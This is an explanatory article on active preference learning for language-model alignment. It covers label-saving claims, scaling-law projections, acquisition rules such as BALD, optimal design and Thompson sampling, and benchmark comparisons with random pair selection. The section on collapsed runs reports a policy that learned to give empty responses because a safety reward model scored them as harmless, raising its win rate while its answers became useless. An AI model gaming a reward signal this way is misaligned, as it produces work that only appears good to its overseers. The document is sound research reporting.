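The savings range from about twofold to ninefold. They partly reflect the use of labels from the reward model, which don't count toward the label budget, since both SEA and AERO train the policy on some of these. The figures are rough because most of the scores come from single runs, and the final scores that Singhal and colleagues repeated have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.5 points on the smaller models. One control isolates the effect of how prompts are chosen. On the smallest model, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. Over three runs, the average win rate with random prompts was lower at every query count the two versions shared.

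These ratios can make a small improvement look large. On the 8-billion-parameter model, online DPO gained only about a point between 25,600 and 38,400 queries. When a baseline has almost stopped improving, a slightly better method will appear to save many labels. The same applies to the tenfold saving over offline training, and even more to the projection.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of offline training and another to those of the information-directed procedure. Both have the form

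$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. At $n=a$ the win rate is 50%, the same as the starting policy's against itself. The exponent $b$ determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. Each doubling of the labels multiplies the loss rate, $1-w$, by $2^{-b}$.

To find the saving at some number of labels, one reads the win rate from the information-directed curve and asks how many offline labels would give the same one. With subscripts 1 for the information-directed procedure and 0 for offline training, the two win rates are equal when $(n_0/a_0)^{b_0}=(n_1/a_1)^{b_1}$. The saving $G=n_0/n_1$ is then proportional to $n_1^{\,b_1/b_0-1}$. If it is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, then

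$$\frac{b_1}{b_0}=1+\frac{\log(1000/10)}{\log(1{,}000{,}000/20{,}000)}=1+\frac{\log 100}{\log 50}\approx 2.2.$$

So the projection assumes that the information-directed procedure, besides having a head start, keeps improving with an exponent more than twice the offline one over a further fiftyfold increase in labels. If the exponents were equal, the saving would stay at a factor of 10. With a ratio of 1.5 it would be about 70 at a million labels, and with a ratio of 2 it would be 500. A 10% error in the ratio would change the projected saving from 1,000 to about 430 or 2,300, depending on the direction of the error.

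Under this relation, the saving falls to a factor of 1, or no saving, at about 2,800 labels, and offline training would do better below that. The fitted curves are least reliable at such small budgets, since they go below 50% for any $n$ smaller than $a$. Still, a team with 2,000 labels shouldn't assume it will save nine-tenths of them.

Policies can differ only modestly even when one method needs a thousandth as many labels as the other. The next table uses made-up values for the offline exponent (0.1) and the offline win rate at 200,000 labels (70%), along with the exponent ratio just calculated.

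| Labels | Offline win rate | Information-directed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 62% | 70% |
| 200,000 | 70% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 87% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 87% | Not needed |

In this example, the procedures would differ by 13 percentage points with a million labels each. That is a substantial improvement, but most of the factor of 1,000 comes from how slowly offline training improves.

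The projection also depends on the form of the curve, which assumes that the win rate can approach 100%. Some prompts leave no room for improvement. If the starting policy already gives the best answer to a question about sentiment, such as "Positive.", a better policy will give the same answer and win half the time. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, no policy could get above 95%. The projection extends offline training from 200,000 labels to a billion, so even a small mistake about the ceiling could change it a great deal.

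Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found a different curve for offline labels in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, without training a policy. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The intuition from their theory is that $n$ comparisons cover at most $2n$ responses, and if response quality varies like random draws from a normal distribution, the best of $2n$ responses improves only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

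The curve of Asghari and colleagues implies faster growth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so once the win rate is high, their formula makes the reward on a typical prompt grow roughly as $\log n$. Aouad and colleagues also tested $\log n$. For their smallest reward model with noiseless labels, it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log n}$. It did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log n}$ with noisy labels and slightly worse with larger reward models. The two forms are hard to distinguish using data up to 300,000 labels, but from there to a billion labels, $\log n$ grows by 64% and $\sqrt{\log n}$ by only 28%.

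Suppose, for illustration, that reward is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$ under both procedures, with different constants, and that 20,000 information-directed labels match 200,000 offline ones. A million information-directed labels would then match about 25 million offline ones, a 25-fold saving. A reasonable change of formula can therefore reduce the projected saving by a factor of 40. This calculation isn't a better forecast than the original, because it uses a single match, whereas the original projection uses the measured shape of both curves. Aouad and colleagues also assume that pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, which rules out the information-directed procedure, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

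Even successful scaling laws make predictions with noticeable errors. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checked its extrapolations for agents trained on two games against larger runs and found errors of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. In the made-up example above, an error of that size would be nearly as large as the difference between the procedures at a million labels.

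Nobody is likely to test the full projection. A billion human labels at 50 cents each would cost 500 million dollars, and collecting them at the rate of Meta's busiest week for *Llama 2* would take 77 years. Simulated labels at a cent each would still cost 10 million dollars, and spreading them over the 200,000 prompts would mean 5,000 comparisons per prompt. A partial test would be much easier. The fitted relation predicts a saving of about 29-fold at 50,000 information-directed labels, so matching them should take about 1.5 million offline labels. If 500,000 were enough, the saving would have stopped growing. At a cent each, the simulated labels for this test would cost about 15,000 dollars, plus the cost of training.

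### What the simulation leaves open

The same simulator labels the training pairs and judges the final policies. If it rates confident answers higher even when they are incorrect, a procedure that learns its preferences quickly will also learn this bias quickly, which will raise the win rate without making the answers better. Evaluating on new prompts guards against memorising particular answers, but it does not correct for the simulator's bias.

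In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the ranking of the methods was clearer under the training oracle than under another judge. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO led for most of training when the oracle measured the win rate. On AlpacaEval, AERO finished at 11.71%, SEA at 11.54% and a third exploration method at 11.09%. The standard errors were nearly half a point, and Singhal and colleagues don't claim a winner. On the Qwen model, AERO led under both judges. An advantage measured by the training oracle may therefore shrink under another judge, but it won't necessarily disappear.

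Asghari and colleagues used internal prompts and state that their paper omits details needed to reproduce the work, so outsiders cannot replicate it exactly. AERO, which has public code, appears to be the closest to an independent test so far. It supports the general claim that online training with selected queries needs fewer labels, but it uses DPO instead of the policy update with the nudge and does not cover offline training on 200,000 labels. The Weekly Salt considers the original paper's improvement solid within the simulator, but much less certain to hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

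Human raters could probably keep up with such small batches. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators, a batch of 64 would take 50 to 80 minutes, assuming a 40-hour week. If an update takes a few minutes, the raters could label responses prepared one batch earlier while it runs. But both models have to stay loaded and ready to train for weeks, and someone has to watch for a collapse throughout.

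## Rules for choosing which comparisons to label

Part of the saving that Asghari and colleagues report comes from choosing which responses to compare. An acquisition rule is a method for choosing pairs using only information the team has before the oracle labels them. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, which gives $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, and the rule selects one. A team can also rank pairs across prompts and leave the lowest-ranked prompts unlabelled.

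The baseline is random choice, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration. It samples one response from the policy, then keeps sampling until a different one appears. This uses two responses per query and no scoring. The other rules take more computation, mostly because they work best with more candidate responses to choose from.

### Prompts with many possible answers

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose prompts on which the policy's own distribution is spread out. Their measure is the entropy of the policy's responses, which they estimate from $N$ samples:

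$$H(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

If the policy gives the panicking speaker the warm reply or the curt one with equal probability, the entropy is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the warm reply comes in two equally likely wordings, the entropy rises to 1.04, although raters may not care about the wording. A response's log-probability is also a sum over its tokens, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher. The rule needs no reward model, but it selects only prompts, so the team needs another rule to choose the response pair. Muldrew and colleagues point out that entropy alone doesn't capture how well the model reflects the oracle's preferences, so they also propose a hybrid that keeps the highest-entropy prompts and then ranks response pairs by reward margin.

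### Small and large reward margins

A margin rule ranks pairs by the absolute difference in predicted reward,

$$m(y_1,y_2)=\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big|.$$

The team can compute all 120 margins between sixteen responses from only sixteen scores. With DPO, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, so scoring a response requires running both the policy and the starting policy on it.

Yang and colleagues chose to label the comparisons with the smallest margins, where each response's predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%. They suggest that a small margin may also mean the policy hasn't yet learned to distinguish the two responses any better than the starting policy did.

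Muldrew and colleagues rank pairs by the same quantity but in the opposite order, because DPO weights each labelled pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y^l)-\hat r(y^w))$, which is large when the model has ranked the pair incorrectly. At a margin of 3, a label that confirms the prediction has a weight of 0.05 and one that contradicts it has a weight of 0.95. At a margin of 0, the weight is 0.5 either way. They expect the model to often be confidently wrong early in training, when large corrections would help most.

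Which argument is right depends on how often the confident predictions are wrong. Let $q$ be the predicted chance that the first response wins and $\rho$ the oracle's actual chance of choosing it. Averaged over possible labels, the net push on the margin is proportional to $|q-\rho|$. If $q=0.95$ and the prediction is accurate, confirming and contradicting labels cancel on average, so the net push is zero. If raters are instead evenly split, $|q-\rho|$ is 0.45. Labeling pairs with large margins is therefore a good way to find errors if the model is overconfident, but if its confidence is justified, it mostly yields labels the team could have predicted.

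Yang and colleagues checked this on their own data and found that the implicit reward agreed with the oracle on 63% of pairs chosen for the largest margin within each prompt and 55% of those chosen for the smallest. Accuracy rose with the margin, as they had assumed, but more than a third of the large-margin predictions were still wrong. So neither intuition is obviously mistaken, and a team can't tell from the margin alone which predictions to distrust.

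### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted chance of 50% can mean that the two responses are equally good, so that raters will split. It can also mean that the labels so far don't show which one is better. An ensemble of reward models can separate these cases. Suppose four members predict the chance that the first response wins:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
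| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pair B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on how close the mean is to 50% ranks the pairs equally, even though only the label on pair B can help identify the correct member. All four members make the same prediction on pair A, so its label can't favor one over another. Suppose each member is equally likely to be right at first, and the oracle prefers the first response in pair B. Members 3 and 4 had given that result a 90% chance and members 1 and 2 a 10% chance, so the probability that the correct member is 3 or 4 rises from 50% to 90%.

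Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turn this into a formula. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s prediction, $\bar p$ the mean of the $M$ predictions, and $h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The expected information from a label is

$$I=h(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the team knew which member was right. For pair A, both terms are 1 bit, so the label provides no information. For pair B, the second term is $h(0.1)=0.47$, so the label provides about 0.53 bits. Houlsby and colleagues call this method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). They note that rules based on the first term alone can keep querying noisy cases, because such rules don't separate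 noise in the answers from uncertainty about the model.

The rearranged formula also saves computation, because it needs only the current members' predictions. Finding a label's value directly would mean refitting the model for each possible answer and measuring how much its uncertainty shrinks. For 120 pairs with two possible answers each, that would take 240 refits per prompt.

Infomax, as Dwaracherla and colleagues call it, is a simpler rule that uses the variance of the predicted choice,

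$$s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

This is 0 for pair A and 0.21 for pair B. Christiano and colleagues used the same criterion for clips of robots, and Asghari and colleagues used it for language models. The variance and the information usually rank pairs similarly. However, predictions of 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67 have about the same variance as 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, yet a label provides an expected 0.09 bits in the first case and 0.22 in the second, because the less likely outcome would nearly rule out the three members that predicted 0.001. Both scores take little compute once the members share a large network. With sixteen responses and a hundred members, the variance rule takes 12,000 simple probability calculations per prompt, far less compute than generating the responses.

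Both scores are unreliable when all four ensemble members make the same mistake. The members may agree on 50% for a pair where raters would prefer the same response nine times out of ten. A label on that pair would be useful, but both rules would rank it last.

### Optimal design

Optimal design, a much older branch of statistics, chooses measurements by how well they cover the unknown quantities. Its standard form for preferences assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$. In practice, the features can come from a language model with its last layer removed. A comparison then measures the weights $\theta$ in the direction $z=\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)$, and the information matrix adds up the directions measured so far:

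$$V=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top.$$

The term $\lambda I$, with a small positive $\lambda$, makes the matrix invertible from the start. D-optimality chooses the pairs that increase the determinant of $V$ the most. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$, so a larger determinant means less overall uncertainty.

Suppose there are two features, warmth and length, and $\lambda=1$. After three comparisons of replies that differ only in warmth, by 1, $V$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so its determinant is 4. A fourth comparison of the same kind would raise the determinant to 5. A comparison of replies that differ only in length, by 1, would instead raise it to 8, so D-optimality picks that one.

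In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues extend the method from pairs to longer lists that raters rank. They prove that the best division of queries among the lists also minimises the largest remaining uncertainty on any list (G-optimality). With $d$ features, there is always a best division that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ lists, however many are available, though it may query the same list repeatedly. Finding a best division is a convex optimisation problem, so every local optimum is also a global one, and the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of lists.

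These scores don't depend on any labels, so a team can compute the whole selection in advance. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) see this as an advantage in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, because they consider it impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next pair. This approach could suit a first round, when there is no reward model to consult. In later rounds the policy writes new responses, and the team has to repeat the calculation on the features of those responses.

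Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimality use only the width of the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference and ignore where it lies. Suppose one pair's reward difference is between 1 and 5, and another's is between −0.3 and 0.7. G-optimality ranks the first pair higher because its interval is four times as wide, even though the first response is better at every value in that interval. The second interval includes zero, so the better response is still unknown. Their criterion divides the uncertainty by the size of the reward difference and so favours near-ties.

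The Bradley-Terry model gives a further reason to favour close contests. Its full information matrix weights each term $zz^\top$ by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. This weight is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance of winning, so for the same difference in features, the even contest is about five times as informative. But comparing two equally good responses provides almost no information if they are nearly identical, as in an example from Scheid and colleagues. The most informative pairs under this model are close in reward and far apart in content, such as a warm reply without a plan and a brisk reply with one.

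### Gradient-based rules

A gradient-based rule replaces the features with the change that a label would make to the policy's own parameters. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, developed one for raters who judge several qualities separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For a single quality, its score is

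$$u=|q-p|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}.$$

Here $q$ is the policy's implicit preference for the first response, and $p$ is a separate estimator's prediction of the oracle's preference. The vector $\phi$ is the pair's gradient, scaled to a standard length, and gives the direction in which a label on the pair would move the policy's parameters. The matrix $V$ adds up the scaled gradients of the pairs labelled so far, as in optimal design. The first factor estimates how far the policy's preference is from the oracle's, and the second measures how different the update would be from earlier ones. The earlier method ActiveDPO uses only the second factor, so it can select a pair on which the policy is already right.

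This rule takes more compute than scoring responses because each candidate pair needs a backward pass, which calculates how the output depends on every parameter. Vu and colleagues limit the compute by training a small set of additional parameters and compressing the gradient with a random projection.

For pair A, where $q=p=0.5$, the gradient rule gives a score of zero, as BALD does. The two methods differ when the policy gives the first response 60% and the estimator gives it 90%. The gradient rule then scores the pair highly, even if every estimator the team could train would give it 90%, in which case BALD's score would be zero. The policy can still learn from such a pair, but the team may not need to query the oracle, since it could train the policy on the estimator's prediction instead. The gradient rule makes more sense for plain DPO, where the policy learns only from labelled pairs,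 than for a loop in which a reward model already supplies extra training.

### Rules that look for the best response

Optimistic and Thompson-style rules focus on responses that might be very good. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compare several such rules, using a range for each reward. The range extends a fixed number of standard deviations, across an ensemble, on either side of the mean prediction. Suppose the policy has written four replies to the panicking speaker, with these made-up values:

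| Reply | Predicted reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | −1.0 | −1.2 to −0.8 |
| Short and warm | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Warm with a joke | 0.8 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Four paragraphs of reassurance | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 |

Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each reply from its range and picks the reply with the highest. It then repeats the draw until a different reply has the highest reward. A reply's chance of being picked therefore roughly matches its chance of being the best. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, each draw picks a random member of the ensemble and uses that member's scores for all the replies.

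Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, which Melikidze and colleagues introduce, pairs the highest reply in one draw with the lowest in another. Their second new rule, DeltaUCB, involves no chance. Writing $\bar r$ for the top of a range and $\underline r$ for the bottom, it selects

$$\arg\max_{y\neq y'}\;\sigma\big(\bar r(y)-\underline r(y')\big),$$

the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. Their version of infomax selects the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities. For the four replies, the rules choose as follows:

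| Rule | Pair sent to the oracle |
|---|---|
| Smallest margin | Short and joking |
| Largest margin | Short and curt |
| Infomax | Joking and four paragraphs |
| Double Thompson sampling | Short and joking, 81% of the time |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | Curt, with short (57%), joking (36%) or four paragraphs (7%) |
| DeltaUCB | Joking and curt |

Once the ranges are known, all of these choices take almost no computation. The ranges need care, because they treat the errors in two rewards as independent. If one member of the ensemble gave every reply 5 extra points, all the ranges would widen, but the members would still agree on every comparison. Melikidze and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps each member's rewards centred near zero. Directly calculating the variance of the predicted choice avoids the problem.

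A team without an ensemble can still favour responses with high predicted rewards by using Boltzmann exploration. This method samples two responses with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\tau)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\tau$ is the temperature. A high $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low $\tau$ nearly always selects the top two. The method ignores uncertainty in the predictions, so it can't distinguish a response that might turn out to be the best from one with the same predicted reward and little chance of being the best.

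### An accurate reward model or a better policy

The table includes pairs with similar rewards, pairs with very different rewards, and a pair chosen only for its uncertainty. The rules choose such different pairs partly because they have different targets. Infomax reduces uncertainty wherever it is largest. Dwaracherla and colleagues warn that it can use labels to refine the reward estimate for a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling skips such responses and compares the leading candidates, which tend to have similar rewards.

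Errors in predicted reward matter most for the final policy when they could change which responses it favours. If the starting policy gives the four replies equal probability and the KL coefficient is 0.2, the best policy under the predicted rewards gives the short reply 72% of the time, the joking one 27% and the four-paragraph one 1%. If the true reward of the four-paragraph reply is −0.8, the bottom of its range, correcting the error would change the policy by about one percentage point. If it is 1.2, the top of the range, the policy should give that reply 67% of the time. Underestimating this reply's reward therefore affects the policy much more than overestimating it by the same amount, which is why we look at the top of the range.

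Broad accuracy is still useful because it limits over-optimisation. A reward model that is accurate only on the current best responses may overrate unusual responses that the policy finds before the next labels arrive. A team therefore has more reason to spread its labels widely if it runs a few long rounds than if it runs many short ones, when it can concentrate on the best responses.

The wide-gap rules aim instead to produce good training examples. Melikidze and colleagues build on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. They argue that rules which seek the best response often pair two strong answers, and that models learn less from such pairs. In the example, if the predicted rewards are right, a rater prefers the short reply to the joking one 55% of the time, so 45% of labels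 would train a DPO policy in the wrong direction. When the joking reply is paired with the curt one, the rater prefers the better reply 86% of the time, so the label is much less noisy.

But this also makes the label easier to predict. The ranges put the joking reply's chance of beating the curt one between 69% and 94%, so the oracle's label is unlikely to reveal anything about which is better. One baseline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses no labels. It pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's response is better. A team with a tight budget could also assume the winner in its most predictable pairs and save its queries for the others.

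The case for wide gaps is therefore clearest when DPO trains directly on the labelled pairs. With a separate reward model, the policy learns from scores on new responses, so the labelled pairs don't have to contain good examples for it to imitate. Wide gaps may still help the reward model learn, and Melikidze and colleagues report good reward models from wide-gap data. However, their candidates came from thirty different models, and a single policy late in training would offer fewer wide gaps.

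### Near-duplicates in a batch

Most of these rules score one pair at a time, but a team usually buys many labels before it updates anything. BALD was designed for choosing a single example and retraining immediately. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that later users, whose models are slow to retrain, usually take the highest-scoring examples together. This values the batch at the sum of the individual scores, as if each label would be just as useful after the others had arrived.

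Suppose a reward model has too little data to predict whether raters like long replies. Pairs of a short and a long reply will then have high uncertainty scores on many prompts, and they might make up most of a batch of the 1,000 top-scoring pairs. The first few dozen labels could be enough to show whether raters like long replies, and the rest would mostly repeat that information.

The four-member ensemble shows the size of the effect. Pair B and a near-duplicate from another prompt both have predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, while pair C has predictions of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Each pair is worth 0.53 bits alone, so a rule that adds up scores gives any two of them the same total. But B and its near-duplicate are worth only 0.74 bits together, because both labels help to separate members 1 and 2 from members 3 and 4. B and C together are worth the full 1.06 bits, because C's label helps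 to separate members 1 and 3 from members 2 and 4.

BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) builds on this method and gives its score for a batch of $b$ examples as $I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\omega)$, the information that all the labels together carry about the model's parameters $\omega$. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of answers. There are $2^{64}$ combinations for 64 comparisons, so large batches need an approximation.

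Optimal design can avoid duplicates with less computation, because its determinant already depends on the whole batch. Vu and colleagues apply it to gradients by selecting one pair, adding its gradient to $V$ as if the label had arrived, rescoring the remaining pairs and repeating. In the example with warmth and length, the first comparison of lengths doubles the determinant from 4 to 8. A second would raise it by 50% and a third by about 33%, so other kinds of pair soon score higher. After each choice, a standard formula updates $V^{-1}$ without a new matrix inversion, and the team doesn't have to recompute any gradients. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in $\log\det V$. The bound guarantees how well the batch covers different gradients, but Vu and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

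Some simpler procedures also limit duplication. Asghari and colleagues choose one pair for each of many random prompts, which at least keeps the subjects varied, whereas ranking all pairs across prompts can fill a batch with a single kind of comparison. Thompson-style rules add variety through random draws. Small batches also help, because the scores change as soon as the models are trained on the new labels. A diversity term therefore matters most to a team that selects thousands of pairs at once from a much larger pool.

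## Whether chosen comparisons beat random ones

Picking pairs at random takes almost no computation and needs no theory about which labels are useful. An acquisition rule is worth using only if it leads to a better policy with the same number of labels, or an equally good one with fewer. Researchers have tested several rules against random choice, with results ranging from equally good policies with one-sixth as many labels to worse policies than random pairs produce.

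### Margins between one policy's responses

Muldrew and colleagues ran an early test with models of about a billion parameters, on a sentiment task and a summarisation task. They used GPT-4 to label the preferences because it was more consistent than the cheaper GPT-3.5. When asked twice about the same 50 pairs, GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. After each batch of labels, they went back to the starting policy and trained it with DPO on all the labels collected so far. Their method of choosing pairs improved the win rate by 1% to 6% on average compared with random choice.

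Their method favours pairs with a large implicit reward margin, but Yang and colleagues later found that pairs with the smallest margins worked better than those with the largest. They used the same Llama 3 policy and oracle as in their test of schedules, with 20,000 instructions. In one experiment they used the margin to choose the pair within each instruction, and in another to choose which instructions to label. In both, training on small-margin pairs gave the best policy after one round, followed by random pairs and then large-margin pairs. When they chose the pair within each instruction, this order held at every number of labels they tried.

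When choosing among instructions, the three methods had to reach the same result at 20,000 labels, because by then each had labelled every pair. The policy trained on small margins first did better at 15,000 labels than at 20,000, so adding the pairs with the largest margins made it worse. The policy trained on large margins first improved significantly over the same stretch, when the small-margin pairs were added. Yang and colleagues also tried dividing each response's implicit reward by its length before comparing, in case the rule was only picking up differences in length, but this didn't help.

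Yang and colleagues suggest that large margins worked for Muldrew and colleagues because they started from a barely trained model with very few labels, so the bigger updates from large margins were useful. Before any DPO training, however, the policy is identical to the starting policy, so every implicit reward is zero and choosing the first batch by margin amounts to choosing at random. Yang and colleagues' policy had already been through a round of DPO, so its margins were meaningful.

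Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran a much larger test of the older rule. They selected the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin, and compared these with random pairs from the same policy. The policies were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7 billion), Gemma (2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. Each run trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs. If each pair was used for four updates, as the settings suggest, a run used about 10,000 labels.

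There were 27 combinations of prompts, policy and judge, with three runs of each method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and the rule in 10. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule has no consistent advantage. With the GPT-5 judges, which were probably the most reliable, it did worse than that:

| Prompts | Policy | Judge | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
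| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

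The win rates are against the policy before preference training, so 50% means no improvement. On general instructions, the policy performed about as well as before, even after the rule had used its whole label budget.

### Collapsed runs

Oh and colleagues also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks, such as multiple-choice science questions, to see whether preference training had damaged its general abilities. With weaker judges, the training sometimes damaged them while the win rate kept rising. In one run, Gemma trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500 every sampled response was empty and the win rate was above 70%, presumably because an empty response is harmless. In another run, a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa answered a question about naphthalene with a remark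 about a rigged election.

The rule's best results came from preventing such collapses. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma policies trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa. Those trained on chosen pairs gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa. The random-pair results had standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 points over only three runs, which suggests that one run collapsed and the others lost much less. Llama 3.2 with DeBERTa similarly lost 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with chosen ones.

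Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may steady training in fragile cases like these, but their results on general instructions make this doubtful. On those instructions, Llama 3.2 with DeBERTa lost 9.4 points with actively selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, Qwen3 and Gemma lost more than 9 points under both methods. Across all 27 combinations, the standard deviation exceeded 10 points six times for random selection and three times for active selection. If each of these cases reflects one collapsed run, random selection had 6 collapses in 81 runs and active selection had 3, a difference that could easily be chance. A team worried about collapse can monitor response length and benchmark accuracy during training, which takes no preference labels.

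### Wide gaps between thirty models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues report the largest gains from selection. For each prompt, they generated responses with 30 open models from 12 families instead of using the policy's own. An acquisition rule chose two responses, and a large model supplied the preference label. They trained an ensemble of reward models on each batch before selecting the next. Finally, they used the collected pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained models, in points out of 100. The policy's score is an average over benchmarks for mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat.

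| How the pair was chosen | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after the judge had rated every one | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, with the large one assumed to win | 13.7 | 10.0 |

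Based on repeated runs, Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as significant. The two rules that select for wide gaps in quality clearly beat random choice on both measures. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claimed five-sixths reduction in labels. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

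More than half of Double Reverse Thompson Sampling's advantage over random choice came from the chat benchmark, where it gained 25.9 points and random choice gained 7.7. In mathematics, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4. The ranking held on three other prompt collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, and the wide-gap rules stayed among the best when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods. Random choice also did well with those methods, but only on large datasets. The researchers tuned the settings of the selection rules. A team with a single label budget can't do this by trying each setting on fresh labels.

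The policy results are harder to interpret because the pairs in the last row of the table needed no oracle labels, yet they trained the best policy. For DPO, much of the benefit of wide-gap pairs therefore doesn't seem to depend on the oracle's labels. The reward model did need those labels, and the pairs in that row trained it far less well than random pairs did. A team that trains a separate reward model should therefore expect results closer to those in the second column, where the wide-gap rules beat random choice by 3 to 6 points.

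### Smaller budgets and right answers

Vu and colleagues tested their gradient-based rule, OGC-DPO, with only 1,800 labels, bought in six rounds of 300. Their oracle judged several qualities separately, and each judgement used up one label. In every round, the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts gave 3,000 candidate pairs. They compared OGC-DPO with random choice and two earlier methods: ActiveDPO, and APO, which selects uncertain pairs using the policy's features. On a safety dataset with two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, the average rewards were:

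| Policy | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

The OGC-DPO policies also did better when judged by GPT-4o, which had not supplied the training labels. For Llama, the OGC-DPO policy had a win rate of 76.4% against the untrained version, compared with 66.5% for the policy trained on randomly chosen comparisons. For Gemma, the two win rates were within a percentage point. On two other datasets, with four and five qualities, OGC-DPO again had the highest average reward for every policy, but it led random choice by only 0.1 to 0.7 on a scale of 100. Differences that small are hard to trust because the reported error bars come from repeated evaluations and may not include variation between training runs.

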